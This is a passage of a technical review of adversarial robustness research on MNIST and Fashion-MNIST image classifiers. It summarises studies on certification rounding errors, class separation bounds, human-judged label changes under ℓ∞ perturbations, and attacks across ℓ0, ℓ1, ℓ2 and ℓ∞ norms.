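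The loss is small, but Murray also showed that ignoring rounding can produce false certificates. Murray tested the certifier from *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025), which has a machine-checked proof that its calculations are correct. Murray found images that it certified wrongly, but only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the usual ℓ2 radii, a PGD search among 8-bit images found no false certificates on the normally trained networks.

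Murray then assumed an attacker who can change the network itself. Adding a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting its effect from the output leaves the exact calculation almost unchanged, but the large numbers greatly magnify rounding errors. The altered MNIST network still had 98.33% clean accuracy, and the older certifier certified 9,549 test images at a radius of 0.3. PGD found counterexamples for 24 of them. On a similarly altered Fashion-MNIST network, PGD found counterexamples for 204 images, or 2.5% of those certified. Murray's certifier, which accounts for rounding, did not certify any of these images, and certified nothing at the customary radii on the altered networks.

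## Radii large enough to change the true label

A certified prediction can still be wrong for some images in the perturbation ball if the radius is large enough to change what people see. Measurements on the dataset images alone do not rule out perfect robustness on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. However, experiments with human judges suggest that 0.4 is far too large for digits and that even 0.3 changes the true label of some.

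### How far apart the classes are

No classifier can be perfectly robust at radius ε if two images of different classes lie within 2ε of each other. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between MNIST classes. The smallest ℓ∞ distance between two training images with different labels was 0.737, and the smallest between a test image and a training image of another class was 0.812.

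Halving these distances gives about 0.37 and 0.41, both above 0.3, so at ε = 0.3 the balls around two training digits with different labels never overlap. At ε = 0.4, at least one such pair of balls overlaps because the images are only 0.737 apart, which is less than 2ε = 0.8, so no classifier can be perfectly robust on the whole training set.

Yang and colleagues give 0.1 as the typical MNIST radius, which makes the separation more than seven times the radius. At 0.3, the separation is only about two and a half times the radius, and a separation of less than twice the radius would be a conflict. They did not compare the test images with one another, although perfect robust accuracy on the test set depends on those distances. Still, the 10,000 test images probably don't contain a much closer pair than the 60,000 training images do.

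Yang and colleagues prove that a perfectly robust classifier exists if the classes are separated. Their classifier gives an image the label of the class with the nearest member. If an attacker moves a training image of a 7 by 0.3, the result is within 0.3 of a 7 and, by the triangle inequality, at least 0.737 − 0.3 = 0.437 away from every training image of another digit, so the classifier still labels it "7". They conclude that a classifier can be robust without losing accuracy, and they attribute the accuracy losses seen in practice to current training methods.

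The proof assumes that the classifier knows every image in each class. In fact, it can compare a new image only with the stored training images, and a new 7 may be farther from the nearest stored 7 than from a stored 1. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) calls this a misalignment problem and notes that it can occur even when the classes are well separated. It is a real risk on MNIST under ℓ∞ because two handwritten 7s seldom cover exactly the same pixels, and one pixel that is black in one image and white in the other is enough to put them at distance 1.

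### Errors that no classifier can avoid

The smallest distance between classes may depend on a single odd pair of images. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, instead calculated how many errors the overlapping balls force on any classifier. For two classes with k images each, the calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the distance between every image of one class and every image of the other.
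2. Link two images if they are at most 2ε apart.
3. Find the largest possible number M of linked pairs in which no image appears twice.
4. Divide M by 2k to get the lowest possible error rate.

The classifier makes at least one error on every linked pair, because the attacker can turn both images into the same one. The pairs must not share images, or a single error could be counted more than once.

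Suppose there are three images of a 3 (A, B and C) and three images of a 7 (P, Q and R). A is linked to all three 7s, and B is linked to P. At most two of these four links can be chosen without sharing an image, such as A with Q and B with P. Any classifier must therefore fail on at least two of the six images. A classifier can fail on only A and P, because the other four images have no links between them. Bhagoji and colleagues prove that the bound is always exact in this sense when the classifier can be any function.

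The name comes from optimal transport, the theory of how to move one collection of things onto another at the lowest cost. Here, moving an image onto a linked image of the other class has cost 0, and any other move has cost 1. If C is the lowest average cost, the lowest possible error is (1 − C)/2. In the example, one image out of three has to move onto an image it isn't linked to, so C is 1/3 and the error is again 1/3.

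Bhagoji and colleagues used 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7, which are the digits 3 and 7 in MNIST and dresses and sneakers in Fashion-MNIST. Under ℓ∞, the lower bound on classification error was almost always zero on both datasets except at ε = 0.5, where every image can become uniform grey. At ε = 0.1 and 0.3, overlap between the two classes' perturbation balls therefore does not explain why a classifier would fail on them.

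This is encouraging but limited evidence for Fashion-MNIST, which Yang and colleagues did not measure. A dress and a sneaker are much easier to tell apart than a shirt and a coat. Bhagoji and colleagues say that results for other pairs of classes were similar but do not include them.

Under ℓ2, the bound rises above zero as the radius grows. Bhagoji and colleagues compared it with the error of adversarially trained networks, which had 99.9% clean accuracy on both two-class problems. The networks' error under PGD exceeded the bound, and the gap widened with the radius. Training no longer converged beyond an ℓ2 radius of 3.8 on MNIST and 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST, which equals a change of about 0.14 and 0.17 per pixel when spread evenly over the image. Failed training does not prove that robustness is impossible at these radii, but Mądry and colleagues had already suspected that an ℓ2 change of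 4.5 can turn one digit into another.

With more than two classes, counting separate pairs can miss some forced errors. If a 3, a 5 and an 8 are all linked to one another, a classifier can be right about only one of them, so it must make two errors, but counting separate pairs gives only one. A two-class bound is therefore still valid for a ten-class classifier, but it may be too low. *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds* (2024) addresses the multiclass problem.

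### How far an error region spreads

Another argument for unavoidable failure starts from the mistakes a classifier makes on unmodified images. In some high-dimensional spaces, any region that holds even 1% of the probability lies close to almost every point. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure. If images were distributed this way, every classifier with an error rate of 1% would have an adversarial example close to almost every image.

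Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested whether the standard datasets are concentrated like this. For an error rate α and a radius ε, they wanted to know

h(α, ε) = the lowest share of images within ε of E, over all regions E that hold at least a share α of the images

A classifier with a clean error of α has to fail on at least this share of images under attack. There are too many possible regions to try them all, so they searched for a region that spreads slowly:

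1. Find the training images in the most crowded parts of the dataset, judged by the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour.
2. Sort these images into clusters, ten of them for Fashion-MNIST, and draw the smallest box around each cluster.
3. Widen every box by ε on all sides, and treat everything outside the widened boxes as the error region.
4. Adjust the number of images in the clusters until the region holds at least 1% of the images for MNIST, or 5% for Fashion-MNIST.

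An attacker cannot push an image from one of the original boxes into the error region, because the widened border separates the two. Only images outside the original boxes are at risk. The table gives the average results on test images over ten runs.

| ε | MNIST, error region | MNIST, within ε of it | Fashion-MNIST, error region | Fashion-MNIST, within ε of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23% | 3.64% | 5.92% | 11.56% |
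| 0.2 | 1.11% | 5.89% | 6.00% | 14.82% |
| 0.3 | 1.15% | 7.24% | 6.13% | 18.87% |
| 0.4 | 1.21% | 9.92% | not tested | not tested |

On Fashion-MNIST, an error region with about 6% of the images grows to about 12%, 15% and 19% at the three radii. Concentration alone therefore does not require a classifier with 6% clean error to fail on more than about 19% of the images at ε = 0.3. Actual networks fail much more often. Durgule's network trained at 0.1 failed on 27% of the images at that radius, and Ding and colleagues' network failed on almost 35% at 0.3. The comparison is not quite fair, because those networks also made more mistakes on unmodified images.

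Mahloujifar and colleagues made a fairer comparison on MNIST by matching the clean error of Mądry and colleagues' network. At a radius of 0.3, they found a region that grows from 1.35% to 8.28% of the images, while the network failed on 10.70% under the strongest attack. They conclude that the network is close to the limit of robustness for digits. The evidence does not fully support this conclusion, because they searched only regions of one shape, and a region of another shape might grow more slowly.

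The results rule out one explanation for the failures of clothing classifiers, but they do not show that a better classifier can be trained in practice. They describe a region of images rather than a trained classifier, and Mahloujifar and colleagues accept that training a network whose errors fall only in that region may be infeasible.

Their definition of an error also differs from the usual one because it compares the classifier's answer with the true label of the perturbed image. A classifier that answers "1" after an attacker has turned a 7 into a 1 is therefore correct. The calculation does not determine how often this happens.

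### Images missing from the datasets

Class separation, the transport bound and the concentration estimate all depend on the images in a dataset. MNIST's digits are centred, straightened and almost purely black and white. A grey smudge that looks slightly more like a 1 than a 7 is not among them, so it can't reduce the measured distance between the classes, even though an attacker can produce it and people can label it.

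Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, set out to make such images within the usual ℓ∞ limits. They were looking for invariance-based adversarial examples, images that people give a new label while the classifier keeps the old one. Their program started from 100 random MNIST test images and treated each one as follows:

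1. Choose a target digit that resembles the original. For a 1, the target is a 7 or a 4.
2. Rotate training images of the target digit by up to 20 degrees, shift them by up to 6 pixels, slant them by up to 20% and resize them by up to 50%.
3. Pick the altered training image that is closest to the original.
4. Move each pixel of the original towards that image, by at most ε.

As Step 2 shows, the separation of 0.737 is misleading because a rotated and shifted 7 is still a 7 but can match a given 1 much better than any 7 in the dataset does.

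If both images are purely black and white, step 4 at ε = 0.3 fades pixels that belong only to the original digit from 1 to 0.7 and brightens pixels that belong only to the target digit from 0 to 0.3. The original is still more than twice as bright as the target. At ε = 0.4 the values are 0.6 and 0.4, and at ε = 0.5 they are equal. A small increase in the radius can therefore change which digit a person sees.

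One of the researchers also altered 50 random test images by hand, trying to change the digit he or she saw, in an editor that enforced the limit on each pixel. Neither method used a classifier, so the same images could test any network.

### Forty judges

Tramèr and colleagues showed the images to 40 people, who each labelled 100 digits, half of them altered. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original.

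| Images | ε | Share with a changed label |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0 | 0% |
| Made by the program | 0.3 | 21% |
| Made by hand | 0.3 | 26% |
| Made by the program | 0.4 | 37% |
| Made by hand | 0.4 | 88% |

All the judges agreed on 98 of the 100 unmodified digit images, and over 90% agreed on the other two, so careless labelling can't explain the changes.

At an epsilon of 0.4, a person using an image editor could change the true label of nearly nine in ten digits, so the assumption that small perturbations preserve the label fails at that radius. At 0.3, most digits kept their label even when someone tried to change it by hand.

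The 21% at 0.3 may be too high. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, an earlier version of the study, gives the same percentage in its table, but its text says that only 14 of the 100 images changed label under the 70% rule. Under that rule, 74 kept their original label and 12 had no clear majority. The 21% probably counts every image whose most common label changed, whether or not 70% of the judges chose the new one. The later paper used that looser criterion to select images for its classifier tests, and the percentages it reports for them fit a set of 21 images.

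The samples are also small. By the usual formula for sampling error, 21 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 14% and 30%. For the hand-made images, the range is about 16% to 40% at ε = 0.3 and 76% to 94% at 0.4. If each judge saw 50 altered images, the judges made 2,000 judgements across at least 300 altered images. The average image therefore had fewer than seven judges, and one person's choice could decide whether an image met the 70% rule.

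The rates are too low in another respect, because they count only the changes that one simple program and one person found. Tramèr and colleagues say that their ℓ∞ procedure could probably be improved, and the gap between 37% and 88% at ε = 0.4 shows how much the program missed. Even if an image kept its label in this study, its ball may still contain an image with a different label.

### A certificate that protects the wrong answer

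Tramèr and colleagues used the judges' labels to test a robust classifier in a different way. They chose a network that Huan Zhang and others had published in 2019, which had a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at ε = 0.4.

On the 100 images the program made at a radius of 0.4, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the judges' on only 63% (the paper's introduction gives 60%). On the 50 hand-made images, its label matched the judges' on 12%, close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

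The certificate is correct. The network keeps its answer throughout the ball, so it is wrong when the digit changes. The two results mostly describe the images rather than this particular network. The judges changed the label of 37% of the program's images and 88% of the hand-made ones, so any classifier that always kept the original label would also score 63% and 12%.

Even a classifier that labels every image as people do would lose points in the standard test, because it changes its answer wherever people would and the test counts each change as a failure. If the hand-made images are typical of the test set, this classifier has a robust accuracy of at most 74% at ε = 0.3 and at most 12% at ε = 0.4. With the more cautious count of 14 changed labels in 100, the limit at ε = 0.3 is 86%.

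Published networks appear to exceed these limits. Mądry and colleagues' network kept 89.3% accuracy at 0.3 under their strongest attack, and the certified network is guaranteed to score at least 87% at 0.4. Part of each score must come from images where the network keeps the original label even though a perturbation within the radius can change the true one. At 0.4 these images account for most of the score, so a network that improved from 80% to 87% would agree less with human judgement. At 0.3 the excess is only a few percentage points by the cautious count, and sampling error could account for much of it.

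### Sensitivity against invariance

A classifier can be too sensitive, changing its answer when the digit stays the same, or too invariant, keeping its answer when the digit changes. Adversarial training and certificates address only excess sensitivity.

Suppose people begin to read a certain 7 as a 1 after an L∞ perturbation of 0.35. A network trained to give the same label for all perturbations up to 0.4 will still label that image a 7. Training at 0.3 avoids this mistake but doesn't cover other images that people still read as a 7. Shifting the digit one pixel to the side can change some pixels by nearly 1, far more than 0.3, yet everyone still sees a 7. No radius includes all the 7s and excludes all the 1s, because L∞ distance is not a measure of how similar images look to people.

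Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a perfect measure of distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. A perfect measure would always place images with the same label closer together than images with different labels. A program could then store one example of each digit and label every new image correctly by finding the nearest example.

A classifier that agreed with people on every input would have neither fault, so the conflict does not force every classifier to have one of them. Such a classifier would still fail a test that requires the same prediction throughout a ball in which the true label changes.

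Tramèr and colleagues tested whether the conflict affects real networks by running several on the images whose label had changed. An undefended network's labels matched the judges' on 33% of these images at ε = 0.3 and 51% at 0.4. For Mądry and colleagues' network, trained at 0.3, the matches were 0% and 16%. For Binary-ABS, a defence that turns each pixel black or white before classifying the image, they were 0% and 8%, although its measured robust accuracy at 0.4 was 60%.

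The difference at 0.3 is based on very few images, since 33% of 21 is seven. In the earlier version of the study, the undefended network did no better than the robust networks, agreeing with the judges on none of the changed ℓ∞ images. In the later version, the undefended network was a ResNet-18, whose design differs from that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which may explain part of its advantage.

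### Small training radii

In a second experiment, Tramèr and colleagues avoided the problem of different designs by training networks of a single design with PGD at radii from 0 to 0.4. They measured the usual robust accuracy and how often the networks agreed with the judges on the changed images.

| Training radius | Accuracy under PGD at 0.3 | Accuracy under PGD at 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0% | 0% |
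| 0.2 | 6% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 7% |
| 0.4 | 93% | 90% |

As the training radius grew, the networks' labels matched the judges' labels less often. Even networks trained at radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one, although changes that small seldom alter a digit. Robustness to PGD disappears just above the training radius, as the table shows, but the excess invariance persists well above it. For example, a network trained at 0.2 has almost no protection against PGD at 0.3, but it is still more likely than an undefended network to miss a real change of digit at 0.3 or 0.4.

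A cautious training radius therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The changed images lie outside the ball of radius 0.1 within which the network was trained to be robust, so its mistakes on them are a side effect of the training, not a failure to achieve its goal. The evidence for this side effect again comes from a few dozen images.

Tramèr and colleagues also cite some evidence in the other direction, from work by Engstrom and others on the raw scores that a network computes before it chooses a label. Two images with different true labels but nearly the same scores are easy to find for ordinary networks and hard to find for robust ones. Robust training seems to make the scores follow real differences more closely when changes to the image are unlimited. Tramèr and colleagues regard this as a separate matter because they studied final labels and limited perturbations.

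### Overly robust features

Training at 0.4 works without lowering accuracy, even if the ball around a 7 contains images of a 1, because MNIST has almost no images whose labels conflict with that training. The closest training images of different classes are 0.737 apart, so very few balls of radius 0.4 around images of different classes can overlap. A network can therefore call a faint 1 a 7 without being penalised on the MNIST data.

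To classify new digits well, the network also needs some property of the image that predicts the label and remains predictive after a change of 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues call such properties overly robust features and give the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 as an example. In MNIST, where the digits have a standard size and position, this number predicts an 8 fairly well, even after perturbations of 0.4. It would presumably be a poor predictor across all the ways a person might write an 8.

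They also constructed a small artificial problem in which the effect is easy to calculate. Each input has a label of +1 or −1 and, among others, two features. Feature x₁ is always half the label, so it is +0.5 or −0.5, and people judge the input by its sign alone. Feature x₂ is +1 or −1 and matches the label with probability

(1 + 1/k) / 2

In the world at large, k might be 100, and x₂ then matches the label 50.5% of the time, which makes it nearly useless. Collecting a dataset removes unusual cases, which can lower k to just above 1. With k = 1.1, x₂ matches the label 95.5% of the time.

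A classifier that uses only x₂ is then about 95.5% accurate on the dataset. It stays that accurate under any perturbation smaller than 1, because no smaller change can reverse the sign of x₂. But a perturbation slightly above 0.5 can reverse the sign of x₁, which changes the true label. At ε = 0.99, the classifier's robust accuracy on the standard test is therefore 95.5%, even though an attacker who changes only x₁ can make it wrong on every input it had classified correctly.

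The artificial problem proves that a classifier can do well on a tidy dataset by using the wrong feature. It can't show which features an MNIST network uses, but the certified network must use some wrong ones, because its prediction stays the same even when a digit is changed enough that people label it differently.

### Training on rotated and shifted digits

If the uniformity of the data causes the problem, training on more varied data should help. Tramèr and colleagues trained further networks against an attacker who first rotates and shifts each digit slightly and then adds a PGD perturbation of up to ε. For each training image, they tried ten random rotations and shifts, ran 40 PGD steps on each result, and kept the strongest attack. This training makes features that depend on a standard position much less useful.

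Large radii became harder to learn, as the explanation predicts. From ε = 0.25 upwards, training converged only if it began at a smaller radius. Robust accuracy against the combined attack fell as ε grew. Networks trained with rotations and shifts agreed with the judges more often than networks trained without them. The remedy is only partial, because the networks trained at large radii still agreed with the judges less often than an undefended network did. The test may also overstate the benefit, since the program that made the changed images used rotations and shifts too.

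### What this implies for clothes

The judges in this study saw only digits, so the study gives no rate for Fashion-MNIST. The calculation for black-and-white images suggests that drawing one garment over another should be difficult at ε = 0.1, because the new garment's pixels would reach a brightness of only 0.1 while the old garment's pixels would still be at 0.9.

A shirt and a coat can differ by only a collar or a line of buttons, and a change of 0.1 in the right pixels might be enough to add or hide such a detail. Tramèr and colleagues cite a study of CIFAR-10 by Sharif and others in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255 (about 0.098) reliably misled human labellers. This is almost exactly the customary radius for Fashion-MNIST, 0.1. The result may not carry over, because an attacker can change three values per pixel in a colour photograph but only one in a Fashion-MNIST image. Still, it is a reason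 to test 0.1 on people before assuming that it preserves the label.

At 0.3, the radius that Ding and colleagues apparently used for Fashion-MNIST, the risk of changing the true label is greater. A perturbation could add a second garment as bright as the faint digits that changed some of the judges' answers, and many garments already contain greys that would help hide the original.

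## Other norms and the objections to the convention

An ℓ∞ ball covers only one kind of change to an image, even if its radius is small enough to preserve every label. Critics of the convention say that robustness inside the ball doesn't carry over to other changes, that pixel distances don't match how people perceive images, that no real attacker obeys such a limit, and that results on easy digits don't predict results on harder images.

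### Large changes to a few pixels

Some of the evidence also uses the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the pixel changes, and the ℓ0 norm, which counts the pixels that changed. If an attacker turns ten black pixels white, the ℓ0 and ℓ1 sizes are both 10, the ℓ2 size is about 3.2 and the ℓ∞ size is 1. If the attacker instead moves all 784 pixels by 0.3, the ℓ1 size is 235.2, the ℓ2 size is 8.4 and the ℓ∞ size is 0.3. The usual MNIST limit, an ℓ∞ size of 0.3, therefore allows the second attack but not the first.

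Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-Based Adversarial Examples*, dropped this limit and attacked the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at ε = 0.3 and opened to public challenge. Their elastic-net attack (EAD) adds an ℓ1 term to the Carlini-Wagner attack and minimises

c · f(x + δ) + β · ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂²

The squared term adds almost no penalty for a very small change, so by itself it tends to spread the perturbation over many pixels. The ℓ1 term penalizes change at the same rate however small the change is, so pixels that contribute little stay unchanged.

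Sharma and Chen computed perturbations on three undefended networks with the same architecture and tested the resulting images on the defended network, without using its gradients. A confidence setting controls how far the wrong label's score must exceed the correct label's on the undefended networks. Raising it usually makes the images more likely to fool other networks too, but enlarges the perturbation. The table gives their untargeted results on 1,000 test images, with perturbation sizes averaged over the successful attacks.

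| Attack | Success rate | ℓ1 size | ℓ2 size | ℓ∞ size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAD, confidence 10 | 39.9% | 19.2 | 2.6 | 0.80 |
| EAD, confidence 30 | 94.5% | 34.3 | 4.2 | 0.97 |
| EAD, confidence 50 | 99.6% | 57.7 | 5.8 | 1.00 |
| PGD, ε = 0.8 | 99.9% | 270.5 | 13.3 | 0.80 |

EAD succeeded on almost as many images as PGD, with much smaller ℓ1 and ℓ2 changes. Sharma and Chen say that its images show minimal visual distortion, but they judged this by eye. The untargeted images they display come from the setting that succeeded only 39.9% of the time. At the highest setting in the table, the average ℓ2 size exceeds 4.5, and Mądry and colleagues suspected that a perturbation of 4.5 could already change the digit. Some of the 99.6% may be images that people would relabel too.

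Sharma and Chen also retrained the network at larger ℓ∞ radii. From 0.4 upwards, its accuracy fell to about 11%, which a network can score by giving every image the same label. Tramèr and colleagues later trained a network that kept 90% accuracy under PGD at 0.4, so the drop at that radius was avoidable. But training at a larger radius could not have stopped EAD, which changes some pixels by nearly 1. At a radius of 0.5, every image can already be turned into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can tell the digits apart.

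### Five networks and three norms

In *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) tested several networks in three norms. They ran many attacks on each network and kept the smallest perturbation found for each image. For ℓ0 they designed the pointwise attack, which adds black and white specks until the network misclassifies the image, then restores the original pixels one at a time as long as it stays misclassified.

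| Network | Unmodified images | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ2, ε = 1.5 | ℓ0, 12 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99.1% | 0% | 8% | 19% |
| Ordinary training, rounded pixels | 98.5% | 64% | 3% | 38% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 98.8% | 88% | 35% | 0% |
| ABS | 99.0% | 8% | 80% | 78% |
| Binary-ABS | 99.0% | 77% | 39% | 82% |

The network trained against ℓ∞ attacks was the most robust under ℓ∞ and the least robust under ℓ0. Changing four pixels fooled it on half the images, compared with nine for the ordinary network. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, conclude from this kind of evidence that the defended network does worse than an undefended one under a slightly broader threat model. That is true here for ℓ0 but not for ℓ2, where the defended network was more robust than the ordinary one even under the later linear-region attack.

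Schott and colleagues also say that the defence performs "not much better than simple input binarization", but their own results show a 24-point gap between the two under ℓ∞. They measured 64% accuracy with rounded pixels, using a wider range of attacks on a different network. This result also supports the suspicion that hidden gradients had inflated the 88.6% that Tramèr and colleagues measured in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*.

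### A classifier that redraws the digit

ABS stands for "analysis by synthesis". Schott and colleagues trained ten separate generators, one for each digit, each of which turns a short list of numbers z into an image of its digit. To classify an image x, the program tries to redraw it with every generator. It tests 8,000 random values of z, improves the best one with 50 gradient steps, and gives each digit c a score that is, up to a constant,

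−‖G_c(z) − x‖₂² / (2σ²) − (penalty for an unusual z)

where G_c(z) is the redrawn image and σ is a fixed scale. The digit with the highest score wins.

In this design, a perturbation of ℓ2 length ε changes the distance between x and any fixed redrawn image by at most ε, which limits how quickly an attacker can change each score. From this, Schott and colleagues derived a lower bound on each image's minimal ℓ2 distance, averaging 0.690 for ABS. The bound assumes that the search finds the best z for each digit. Their attacks needed a median distance of 2.3, so much of the measured robustness remains unproven.

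Binary-ABS rounds the pixels first, which explains its better ℓ∞ result. Its median ℓ∞ distance was 0.44, compared with 0.34 for the adversarially trained network. The adversarially trained network was more accurate at a radius of 0.3, but according to Schott and colleagues, Binary-ABS would have been more accurate at 0.35. Neither version of ABS was strong in all three norms.

Testing ABS is also difficult because an attacker can't easily compute gradients through the search for z. Schott and colleagues concede that this may have given ABS an unfair advantage, and they built an attack specifically for it that moves the image step by step towards the best drawing of a wrong digit. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) introduced a public leaderboard that excludes classifiers with such a search, on the grounds that standard attacks can't evaluate them reliably.

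### Rotations, shifts and flipped pixels

In an appendix to *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees, then ran an iterative ℓ∞ attack. Rotation alone left accuracy above 95%, but adding the attack reduced it to 65% for both the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues and the network with rounded inputs. Also flipping five random pixels per image reduced accuracy to under 50% for both. Galloway and colleagues note that adding the same constant to every pixel can also fool the adversarially trained network.

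Small rotations and shifts can fool a network trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019), Tramèr and Boneh tried every rotation and shift on a grid, up to 30 degrees and 3 pixels. An ℓ∞-trained MNIST network classified only 0.2% of the images correctly under all of them. An ordinary network scored 0.0%, so ℓ∞ training didn't cause the weakness but did little to fix it. Training against rotations and shifts raised the score to 94.6%, but left the network with no accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks.

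### Why two norms can conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that, on some data, no classifier can withstand both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. In their example, each input has a label y, which is +1 or −1 with equal chance. One strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ ≥ 0.5. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1 and mean ηy, where

η = α / √d

for some positive constant α. Take d = 10,000 and α = 2. Each weak feature has a mean of only +0.02 or −0.02, which is tiny compared with its random variation, but the sum of all 10,000 has the correct sign 97.7% of the time.

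An ℓ∞ attacker with a radius of 2η, or 0.04, can shift every weak feature by that amount, which gives each one the mean of the opposite class. An ℓ1 attacker with a radius of 2 cannot do this, because the shifts add up to 400, but it can flip x₀ between +1 and −1.

After the ℓ1 attack, inputs labelled +1 have x₀ = −1 with probability p₀ and weak features with a mean of +0.02. Inputs labelled −1 have exactly the same distribution after the ℓ∞ attack. The two groups are therefore indistinguishable, and any classifier's error rates on them add up to 100%. For example, a classifier that answers "+1" on 30% of such inputs is wrong on 70% of the group labelled +1 and on 30% of the group labelled −1. The same holds with the labels exchanged, so the average error under the two attacks is at least 50%, no better than a constant answer.

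Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar but slightly weaker result for ℓ∞ changes combined with rotations and shifts. They stress that such artificial data are much simpler than real images and that the results don't prove real classifiers must fail. Experiments are needed to determine whether the same conflict is unavoidable for digits.

### Training against several attacks

The obvious response to these failures is to train against more than one kind of perturbation, and Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of doing so. For each image, the "max" strategy trains on whichever attack gives the highest loss, while the "average" strategy trains on all the attacks.

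Ordinary PGD makes slow progress under an ℓ1 limit because the steepest step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. SLIDE, developed for ℓ1 attacks, instead changes a chosen percentage of the pixels with the largest gradients at once and skips pixels where clipping would block the change. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 MNIST test images under combined attacks, including some that use no gradients.

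| Trained against | Unmodified images | ℓ∞, ε = 0.3 | ℓ1, ε = 10 | ℓ2, ε = 2 | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 99.4% | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% | 0.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 99.1% | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 98.9% | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three, average | 97.3% | 76.7% | 53.9% | 58.3% | 49.9% |
| All three, max | 97.2% | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

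The last column counts only images that the network classifies correctly under every attack. Training on all three norms raised this score from 6.8% to 52.4%, but reduced ℓ∞ accuracy by 19 points and clean accuracy by about two. If one network matched the best specialist in each norm and its errors in all three norms fell on the same images, it would score 71.8%. The computation needed for training also grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

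Masked gradients account for part of the shortfall. The networks trained on all three norms learned threshold filters against ℓ∞ attacks, and these filters hid the gradients that the ℓ1 and ℓ2 training attacks needed. Such masking can also lower the training loss. Against gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, the ℓ∞-trained network had a lower training loss than the networks trained on those attacks, although it was far less robust. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on gradient-free attacks, which they expect to require a lot of computation, or extending certified training to several norms, which they expect to give weaker guarantees.

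Results were better for the combination of ℓ∞ attacks with rotations and shifts. The max strategy kept 83.8% accuracy against an attacker who could choose either kind of change for each image, compared with a best possible 91.4%. An attacker who could mix both kinds in the same image reduced accuracy to 62.6%. With half of each budget, for example, this attacker could rotate a digit by up to 15 degrees, shift it by up to 1.5 pixels and then change every pixel by up to 0.15.

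Mixing attacks from two norms, such as ℓ1 and ℓ∞, doesn't help against a linear classifier. If the full ℓ1 attack lowers the margin by 3 and the full ℓ∞ attack lowers it by 5, half of each lowers it by 4, less than the ℓ∞ attack alone. This argument doesn't apply to rotations, because they move features instead of adding a fixed amount to each pixel. A defence can therefore withstand every attack on a list and still fail against a combination. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues that any single, easily defined type of perturbation is probably not enough.

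### What people see

All of these norms measure distance in pixels. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe two ways pixel distance can fail to match what people see. Two images can look alike even when the distance between them is large, as when a photograph is slightly rotated. In their examples from CIFAR-10, small rotations and shifts produced ℓ∞ distances of at least 0.87, although people would still recognise the dog or horse pictured. Images within the distance limit can also look different from each other.

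To test for insufficiency, the researchers recruited 399 people online and asked each to label 25 images. One group saw unmodified images, another saw images altered to fool only a network, and a third saw images altered to fool both people and the network. On MNIST, the researchers used the ℓ0 norm. When they changed about 4% of the pixels, or roughly 31 out of 784, people labeled the images correctly only 3% of the time. Random guessing would score 10%, so most people must have seen a different digit.

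This is strong evidence against a limit on the number of pixels, but it does not bear directly on ε = 0.3, because turning 31 pixels from black to white moves an image far outside that ℓ∞ ball. Sharif and colleagues also state that they are criticising the limits, not claiming that published attacks produce images people misread. An attack program searches for the network's errors and may never find the images that deceive people.

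No one has found an obvious replacement either. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment on when people first notice a difference between two images. It tested pixel norms, distances between a network's internal representations, a standard index of structural similarity, and a measure of how far brightness has to move to turn one image into the other. None matched human judgement. The pixel 3-norm, the cube root of the summed cubed changes, came closest, but even that varied considerably.

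Defenders of the ball reply that it was never meant as a full definition of similarity. Mądry and colleagues called for broader notions of similarity from the start, and Croce and colleagues describe resistance to small ℓp perturbations as "necessary but not sufficient" for robustness. On this view, a classifier that changes its answer after a harmless change inside the ball has a fault, and a classifier that passes the test may still have other faults.

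The reply works only where the perturbation is harmless, so on MNIST it is stronger at an epsilon of 0.1 than at 0.3, where people give some of the perturbed digits a different label. Sharma and Chen also found PGD's noise plainly visible at 0.3, so that radius can't be defended on the grounds that the perturbation is invisible.

### Attackers without a radius

Mądry and colleagues presented their results as evidence that "secure neural networks are within reach". Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) object to this kind of claim in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They argue that papers on defences mostly study "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security problem, and that a paper claiming to improve security should describe at least one plausible attacker who would follow the rules it assumes.

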